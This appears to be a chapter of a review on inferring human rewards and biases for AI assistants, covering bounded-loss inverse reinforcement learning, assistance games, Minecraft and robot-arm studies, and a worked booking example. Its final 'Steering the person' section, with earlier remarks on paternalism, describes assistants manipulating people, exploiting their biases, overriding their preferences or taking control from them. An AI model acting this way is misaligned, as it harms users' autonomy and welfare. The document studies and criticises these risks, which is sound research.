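Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) take a more cautious approach in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* and do not describe the planner. They require only an upper bound ε on how much reward each demonstrator loses through bad planning, and they keep every reward function consistent with that bound. This is the near-optimality assumption again, with a fixed limit in place of Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's prior over the size of the loss.

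Their method summarises a demonstrator's behaviour by its *occupancy* d, the share of discounted time that the demonstrator spends on each pair of state and action. The return under a reward function r is then the sum of r(s, a) · d(s, a), written r · d. Rewards are non-negative and add up to one over all pairs, which fixes the scale of ε. A reward function r stays in the *feasible set* if every demonstrator k satisfies

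max (r · d′) − r · dₖ ≤ εₖ,

where the maximum runs over all occupancies d′ that are possible in the world. Kim and colleagues show that the feasible set is the solution set of a system of linear inequalities, so standard software can search it.

Suppose Ann and Ben want the same thing, and each makes one choice between a restaurant, a kiosk and going home. Ann has an 80 per cent chance of going to the restaurant and a 20 per cent chance of going to the kiosk. Ben is equally likely to go to the restaurant or go home. The observer sets ε = 0.1 for both.

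| Reward for restaurant / kiosk / home | Ann's loss | Ben's loss | In the feasible set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 0.5 / 0.5 / 0 | 0 | 0.25 | No, because of Ben |
| 0.2 / 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.40 | No |
| ⅓ / ⅓ / ⅓ | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the feasible set can only stay the same or shrink. Kim and colleagues prove that it definitely shrinks if

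ε′ < α/|Z|,

where Z is the set of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, α is the share of time that the new demonstrator spends outside Z, and ε′ is the new demonstrator's bound. The second row of the table shows why. A reward spread evenly over Z gives the earlier demonstrators a loss of zero, so they can't rule it out. The new demonstrator's loss under it is exactly α/|Z|, which for Ben is 0.5/2 = 0.25. Since his bound is 0.1, he rules it out.

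The two theorems on recovery concern the worst remaining error, the largest loss that a truly optimal demonstrator would have under any reward in the feasible set. One bounds this error by the distance between optimal behaviour and some weighted average of the demonstrators' behaviour, plus the average of their ε values with the same weights. Several people with different faults can therefore be as useful as one expert if their faults average out. The other theorem requires that for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator is already near the limit of their allowed loss and would exceed it if that reward were the true one. It doesn't need the demonstrators to be close to optimal, even on average.

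Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which two standard methods keep a fixed error while the error bound for their own method becomes arbitrarily small. One standard method fits a Boltzmann-style model with a separate noise level for each demonstrator, and the other learns from a ranking of the demonstrators. They report that their method did better than the baselines in experiments on a grid and on fine-tuning a language model, and that the results agreed with the theory.

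### The price of a bound

The guarantees hold only if every declared bound is true. If the observer sets ε too low, the feasible set may exclude the true reward. The observer will see no sign of the mistake, because a constant reward satisfies every bound and so the set is never empty. Kim and colleagues treat such uninformative rewards as a separate problem and add criteria for choosing a reward from the set.

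If the observer sets ε high enough to cover a serious bias, the set may contain the opposite of what the person wants. For example, the smoker wants to abstain all the time but smokes during every craving and abstains otherwise. If cravings take up half the time whatever the smoker does, and rewards add up to one, then abstaining is worth ½ in each state, and the smoker earns 0.25 out of a possible 0.5. The observer must therefore allow an ε of at least 0.25 to keep the true reward. But someone who wanted to smoke all the time and behaved in the same way would also lose 0.25, so any bound that includes the true reward also includes its opposite. A tighter bound excludes both and leaves rewards such as one for smoking during cravings and abstaining between them.

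The shrinkage result also relies on a different setting from the multi-task problem. Kim and colleagues consider many demonstrators who share one reward in one world, so all the constraints apply to the same r. If one person has a separate reward in each of N tasks, the behaviour in task i constrains only rᵢ. Any combination (r₁, …, r_N) with each rᵢ in task i's feasible set therefore remains possible. Observing a hundred more tasks would not shrink the first task's set unless the observer also knows something that ties the rewards together or learns from the other tasks that a smaller ε is justified.

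## Assistants that watch a person before helping

Shah and colleagues mention a use for which the multi-task problem seems well suited, an assistant that observes a person for some time before trying to help. Such an assistant would work in four steps:

1. It watches the person in many tasks, including some whose rewards it knows.
2. It uses these tasks to estimate the person's planner D.
3. In a new task, it sees the person's first few choices and looks for a reward function r under which D would produce them.
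4. It works out a good plan for r with a better planner than D, and suggests the plan or carries it out.

The third step requires observing little of the person's behaviour because the assistant already has an estimate of the planner D. The fourth step replaces D but keeps the reward r, so it should correct the person's mistakes without changing their goal.

### One booking, three assistants

Suppose a person always believes that a job will take half as long as it does, and has to book hours in advance for writing a report. Reports take between 10 and 30 hours, with every duration in that range equally likely, and the assistant knows this from past reports. Each unused booked hour is a loss of 1, and each hour of overrun, which makes the report late, is a loss of L. The assistant doesn't know L, which expresses how much the person minds being late.

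One more booked hour saves L if the job would otherwise overrun, and wastes 1 if it wouldn't. The best booking therefore gives an L/(L + 1) chance of finishing in time. For this person L is 9, so they should book 28 hours, which gives a 90 per cent chance. But they believe reports take between 5 and 15 hours, so they book 14.

An assistant that assumes the person is rational calculates that they have a 20 per cent chance of finishing within 14 hours. It infers that L is 0.25, meaning that the person minds a late hour much less than an idle one, and leaves the booking unchanged.

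Another assistant assumes hyperbolic discounting, so that the person knows how long reports take but gives too little weight to a deadline three weeks away compared with the plans they would have to turn down now. If k is 1 per week, the person gives lateness a weight of ¼. This assistant infers that L is 1 and books 20 hours.

The third assistant has learned that the person halves every duration. It infers the correct L and books 28 hours.

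| Assumed planner | Inferred L | Hours booked | Average overrun | Average idle hours | Real loss to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 0.25 | 14 | 6.4 | 0.4 | 58 |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 20 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Halves every duration | 9 | 28 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 9 |

Assuming the wrong bias helps somewhat here, but only because it happens to move the booking in the right direction. If the report were due in one week, the second assistant would book only 16.7 hours, even though the person's mistake would be just as large. An assistant that attributes the mistake to temptation might also block distracting websites, which would not give the person any more time.

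The third assistant lets a report run over when that suits the person best. Someone with the same false belief whose L is really 0.25 would book 7 hours. The assistant would double this to 14, and the report would still run over by 6.4 hours on average.

To learn the right bias, the assistant needs to see jobs where it knows the cost of lateness, such as contracts with a penalty clause. Without that knowledge, comparing booked hours with actual hours isn't enough, because people who don't mind being late also book too few. The jobs should also have deadlines at various distances. A person who thinks every job will take half as long as it does books half the right number of hours whether the deadline is near or far, while a hyperbolic discounter books fewer hours when the deadline is further away.

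The assistant needs months of access to someone's calendar, contracts and perhaps location, and these records also describe colleagues and clients who never agreed to that access. The assistant could delete the records afterwards and keep only its estimate, the factor of two. But the estimate is sensitive too, because an employer could use it to get someone to accept an unrealistic deadline, and a shop could use an estimate of impatience to time its offers.

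### When the bias is a preference

Suppose the assistant sees the booking of 14 hours but isn't sure about the planner. The person may be biased, halving every duration, with an L of 9, or may know the durations and have an L of 0.25. If the person is unbiased, doubling the booking adds 6.1 to their loss. If they are biased, leaving it alone gives a loss 49 higher than doubling it. An assistant that minimises the expected loss will therefore double the booking whenever the probability of a bias exceeds 11 per cent. When the probability is just above that threshold, nearly nine out of ten of the people it corrects have made no mistake.

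This is paternalistic, since the assistant overrules what these people want in order to protect them from an error they haven't made. The large gains to biased people could still justify the rule on average, but that depends on the unit in which we measure losses. The threshold of 11 per cent comes from measuring every loss in idle hours, and the same calculation in late hours gives 82 per cent. We can't tell from behaviour which unit makes one person's loss comparable with another's, so the data don't determine how readily an assistant should correct people.

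The assistant could instead show the person how long past reports took and let them book again. Someone who had underestimated the work should now book 28 hours, and someone who doesn't mind being late should stay at 14. The test is imperfect, because the person may distrust the record or think this report will be different. But the second booking gives the assistant evidence that it couldn't get from the first alone.

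### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed a framework that treats learning about a person and helping them as one problem, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Researchers now usually call this framework an assistance game. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as a game between a person and an assistant who act in the same environment and receive the same reward. At the start, nature draws a reward function r from a known distribution and reveals it only to the person. At each step t, the person takes an action aₜ and the assistant an action bₜ, and both affect the next state. Together they try to maximise

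J(π_H, π_R) = E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ · r(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ)].

The person's policy π_H depends on the state and on r, but the assistant's policy π_R can depend only on what it has seen so far, including the person's past actions. If π_H is fixed, the assistant faces an ordinary planning problem with r as a hidden variable. The planner D produces π_H from r, so the assistant still needs a model of D.

In this framework, the assistant has a reason to ask questions because the answers improve its later help. Suppose it considers an L of 0.25 and an L of 9 equally likely. If it doesn't ask, its best choice is to book 26.4 hours, with an expected loss of 8.2. If it asks and learns the true L, the expected loss drops to 5.5. It should therefore ask if the interruption would bother the person less than 2.7 idle hours would.

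The assistant could also leave the booking at 14 hours and watch what happens when the work overruns. A person who then stays until midnight to finish probably minds being late. Or the assistant could book 28 hours and see whether the person deletes some of them.

By acting, an assistant can also create situations that the person would not otherwise have faced. In the house with two rooms, an observer could determine the reward by comparing the person's behaviour when the door worked and when it stuck. An assistant can create a second set of transition probabilities itself by sometimes holding the door open. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) studies a learner that acts alongside the other agent, and proves that ideal environments for learning the reward exist.

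The original version of the game assumed a rational human. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relaxed this assumption and made the game much faster to solve by using the fact that the person already knows the reward. In their solutions, the person acts partly to teach the robot, and the robot interprets these actions as teaching. People who don't expect anyone to learn from them have no reason to teach, so a planner estimated by watching them before helping may not describe what they do once they know an assistant is trying to understand them.

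### Help that the person can refuse

A biased person may reject help that would be good for them. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, model this with a machine that proposes each action and a person who can allow it or override it. Overriding costs the person some effort c. In their model, the person assumes that the machine will agree with them from the next step on, and overrides a proposal b in state s if

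V(s) − Q(s, b) > c,

where V(s) is the value of the action that the person thinks is best. Both values come from the person's own planner, with all its biases.

One simulation uses a version of the doughnut example. A car drives a hyperbolic discounter to a vegan restaurant, and the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. The machine is given the rewards but has to infer the person's impatience and the cost c. When c was 0.01, the person took over whenever the car tried to avoid the doughnuts. When c was at least 0.4, the car could take the direct route without interference. At 0.21, the person still took over on the direct route, but accepted a detour that was two steps longer and avoided the temptation. The machine learned this in the first episodes, when it tried the direct route and the person took over.

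In another simulation, moves failed 10 per cent of the time, but the person believed that straight moves failed 55 per cent of the time and diagonal ones always did. The machine inferred these beliefs within about ten steps. It then did consistently better than either the person alone or a machine that ignored the person's beliefs. Çelikok and colleagues also gave the person the correct beliefs and the machine the false ones. The machine then learned from the person's overrides to behave almost as well as the person. An override can therefore reveal a mistake by either side, and an assistant that attributes every override to the person's bias will miss its own mistakes.

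The same rule applies to the scheduling assistant. The person believes that a report never takes more than 15 hours, so a booking of 28 looks wasteful. They expect it to produce a loss of 18, compared with 4.5 for a booking of 14. If overriding the assistant adds a loss of 3, the person will accept at most 17.5 hours. That booking reduces the real loss from 58 to about 37, still far above the 9 that the assistant could achieve if the person could not override it.

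More evidence might persuade the person to accept a longer booking, but gathering it can take a long time. Çelikok and colleagues describe a rover that looks for valuable rocks with a sensor that works well at a distance. The machine has an accurate model of the sensor, but the person thinks the sensor is poor. After a good reading from far away, the machine calculates that the rock is very likely valuable, but the person's opinion hardly changes, so the person may not let the rover pick it up. Repeated measurements would eventually convince the person, but could take longer than visiting every rock.

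### Inferring goals and biases while advising

In those simulations, the machine had information about what the person wanted from the start. De Peuter and Kaski (2022) drop this assumption in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*. Their assistant starts without the person's reward or bias and has no earlier tasks to learn from. It can only suggest actions, and it learns from how the person reacts.

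They model a person who first picks an action a and then considers the suggestion a′. The person switches with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β · (Q(a′) − Q(a)))),

where the Q-values are again the person's own, possibly biased ones. With β = 2, a suggestion that seems better by 1 succeeds 88 per cent of the time. When the assistant plans its advice, it repeatedly samples a reward and a bias from its current beliefs and simulates how such a person would respond. It therefore takes account of what it would learn from a reaction as well as the immediate benefit.

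In one test, simulated people planned a day trip, choosing from 100 sights. About half of them had an anchoring bias, which made them refuse to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. Suggesting a distant museum on a favourite subject can help reveal this bias. Over 75 runs, once people had interacted with the assistant 18 times, they made significantly better plans than people using any alternative method. A version that could also change the plan directly was ahead after 8 interactions, partly because it could add sights that an anchored person would never consider. De Peuter and Kaski point out that this version takes some control away from the person.

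The other test was managing the stock of three products for 50 steps. The simulated people planned with a single estimate of demand, which was too high for optimists and too low for pessimists. The table shows the average total reward over 20 runs.

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| No assistance | 123.7 |
| Watch, infer reward and bias, then take over | 165.6 |
| Take over, but hand back control when unsure | 163.1 |
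| Advise and sometimes act | 175.0 |
| Advise only | 185.5 |
| Take over with the true reward | 187.6 |

The second row is closest to an assistant that watches before helping. It shows the best result for that approach, with the assistant taking over after watching ten actions. Advice alone did significantly better and came close to what the assistant could achieve if it knew the true reward.

However, De Peuter and Kaski found only small differences in how well the methods inferred the reward for the day trip, and thought these could not explain the advantage of interaction. They attribute more of it to the person's ability to ignore bad advice, whereas a bad automatic decision takes effect at once. The watching assistant also saw only a few steps of one task, so the test provides little evidence about what it could have learned from longer observation.

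In both tests, the assistant did better when it inferred each person's bias than when it assumed the same bias, or none, for everyone. But the simulated people followed the same kind of model that the assistant used to interpret them, and only the parameters were unknown. De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens when that model is wrong, and they doubt that anyone could create a perfect one for real people.

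### Tests with real users

Laidlaw and colleagues tested an assistance game with people in Minecraft, the block-building video game. The person sees a blueprint of a house, and the assistant has to work out the design from what the person builds. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. The new method, AssistanceZero, trains a network to predict the house and the person's next actions, then uses these predictions to search for a plan.

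The assistant has to train with a simulated person, and the choice of simulation affects how well it performs. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two were reinforcement learning agents that maximised reward, one of them roughly Boltzmann-rational. Both predicted people's actions badly and built too fast, finishing at least 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, whereas people finished 42 per cent. Models that only imitated people predicted their actions well but built too slowly. A model that combined imitation with planning matched people best, finishing 44 per cent. Assistants trained with the two reward-maximising models performed worst. This supports the concern about assuming rationality, in a setting much more complex than the grids.

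In the main study, 16 people each built a house four times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human assistant. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For instance, after someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

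The assistant used one model for everybody and did not estimate each person's biases. People also built from a blueprint they were given, so the study doesn't show how well the assistant would infer a goal they had chosen themselves. For future work, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with chat messages as the actions and another language model playing the user. An assistant trained like this would have a reason to ask clarifying questions.

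Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, tested whether a targeted question could separate a preference from a lapse of attention. Their robot learns from demonstrations how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. If the demonstrations pass a laptop at many different distances, the person may not care about the laptop or may have been concentrating on the cup. In their model, the probability of a demonstrated path is proportional to

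exp(Σ βᵢ · θᵢ · φᵢ),

where φᵢ measures some feature of the path, such as its distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. The behaviour depends only on the product βᵢθᵢ, so a robot can't tell a small θᵢ from a small βᵢ.

The robot looks for features that vary more than they would if the person had been controlling them. It then says which feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations. The request temporarily changes how the person plans by raising βᵢ for that feature. It leaves θᵢ unchanged, so the new demonstrations show whether the person cares about the feature.

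Twelve people gave extra demonstrations to a real robot arm under three conditions. When the robot named the feature, the recovered reward improved by 0.021 on a 0-to-1 scale. It worsened by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when people first watched the robot attempt the task. The difference was statistically significant but small. The robot always named the right feature, which it might not do outside an experiment. When the robot named the feature, the algorithm also gave that feature extra weight when learning from the new demonstrations, so the results combine the effects of the explanation and the weighting.

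### A planner that changes

De Peuter and Kaski assume that the person's policy stays fixed while the assistant learns about it. Real people would probably adapt. The person in the scheduling example might notice that every report takes twice as long as expected and start booking 28 hours. An assistant that still doubled every booking would then reserve 56 hours for a job that never takes more than 30. The average loss would be 36, compared with 9 without help.

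People may also come to rely on the assistant. Someone who knows it will correct the booking may stop thinking about durations and enter whatever number comes to mind. The bookings would then contain much less information about the bias or the goal, and an assistant that kept doubling them would be responding mostly to noise.

The Minecraft study provides a little evidence that people behave differently when they have help. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one imitation model on people building alone and another on people building with a human assistant. When predicting people who had an assistant, the model trained on assisted building had an error of 2.06, compared with 2.15 for the model trained on solo building. The solo model was slightly better at predicting people building alone. The differences are small, and the data come from only five people. These people may also have planned the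 same way in both cases but faced different situations when they had help.

An assistant could respond to drift by giving more weight to recent tasks, although it would then have fewer tasks to learn from. It would also need to keep observing what the person does without help, because if it corrects every booking, it no longer learns what would have happened otherwise. It could leave some unimportant bookings uncorrected as a check, although this would leave the person slightly worse off.

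### Steering the person

An assistant that can influence behaviour can also make its own task easier in ways that don't help the person. If it fills a calendar until only one slot is free, it can predict perfectly when the person will work, but it learns nothing from that choice about what the person wants. If its designers reward it for accepted suggestions, it can offer doughnuts when the person is least able to refuse them.

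Armstrong and Mindermann describe this problem in an appendix, where they imagine a machine that can either leave a person alone or make the person behave in a way that maximises some other reward function. It might do this through manipulative advertising or, in an extreme case, through drugs or brain surgery. Afterwards, the behaviour fits two explanations. Either the person now wants something new and pursues it well, or the person wants the same thing as before and the machine has interfered with their planning. They say that an action *overrides* a person's reward function if it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour has high regret under that function.

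They argue that a machine may override a person even if it assigns the first explanation a very low probability. Suppose a rational person would earn a reward of 10 if left alone. The machine could make this person crave something easy to get. That would reduce their real reward to 9.95, but it would be worth 20 if the craving counted as what the person wants. If the machine gives a 1 per cent probability to the craving being what the person wants, the expected reward from creating it is 0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 9.95 ≈ 10.05, slightly more than the 10 from leaving the person alone.

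A machine can gain by taking control from an irrational person even when it has no doubt about what they want. If bad planning reduces the person's reward to 8, the machine can gain 2 by taking control and pursuing the original goal properly. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot that best served human preferences would take control away from an irrational human. They admit that their formalism doesn't yet capture ideas such as mental integrity and self-determination. It also has no neutral starting point, so failing to make a person perfectly rational counts as overriding them too. By that standard, an assistant that respects the booking of 14 hours overrides the person as much as one that tempts them away from work.

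In an assistance game, the assistant earns the person's real reward, so it gains nothing merely from having a suggestion accepted. But it can estimate that reward only through its model of the planner, and small changes to the objective can again reward it for behavior that doesn't help the person. Laidlaw and colleagues tried to make their early assistants more active by rewarding them only for their own actions. They warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

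Letting the person refuse limits the damage, but less so if the assistant models the person's biases accurately. De Peuter and Kaski warn that an assistant could exploit those biases to weaken the person's control. Ordinary help can work in much the same way. To avoid the doughnut shop, the car found a detour that the person disliked, but not enough to take the wheel. That helps someone who wants to eat at the vegan restaurant, but a company paid to take people somewhere else could use the same calculation.
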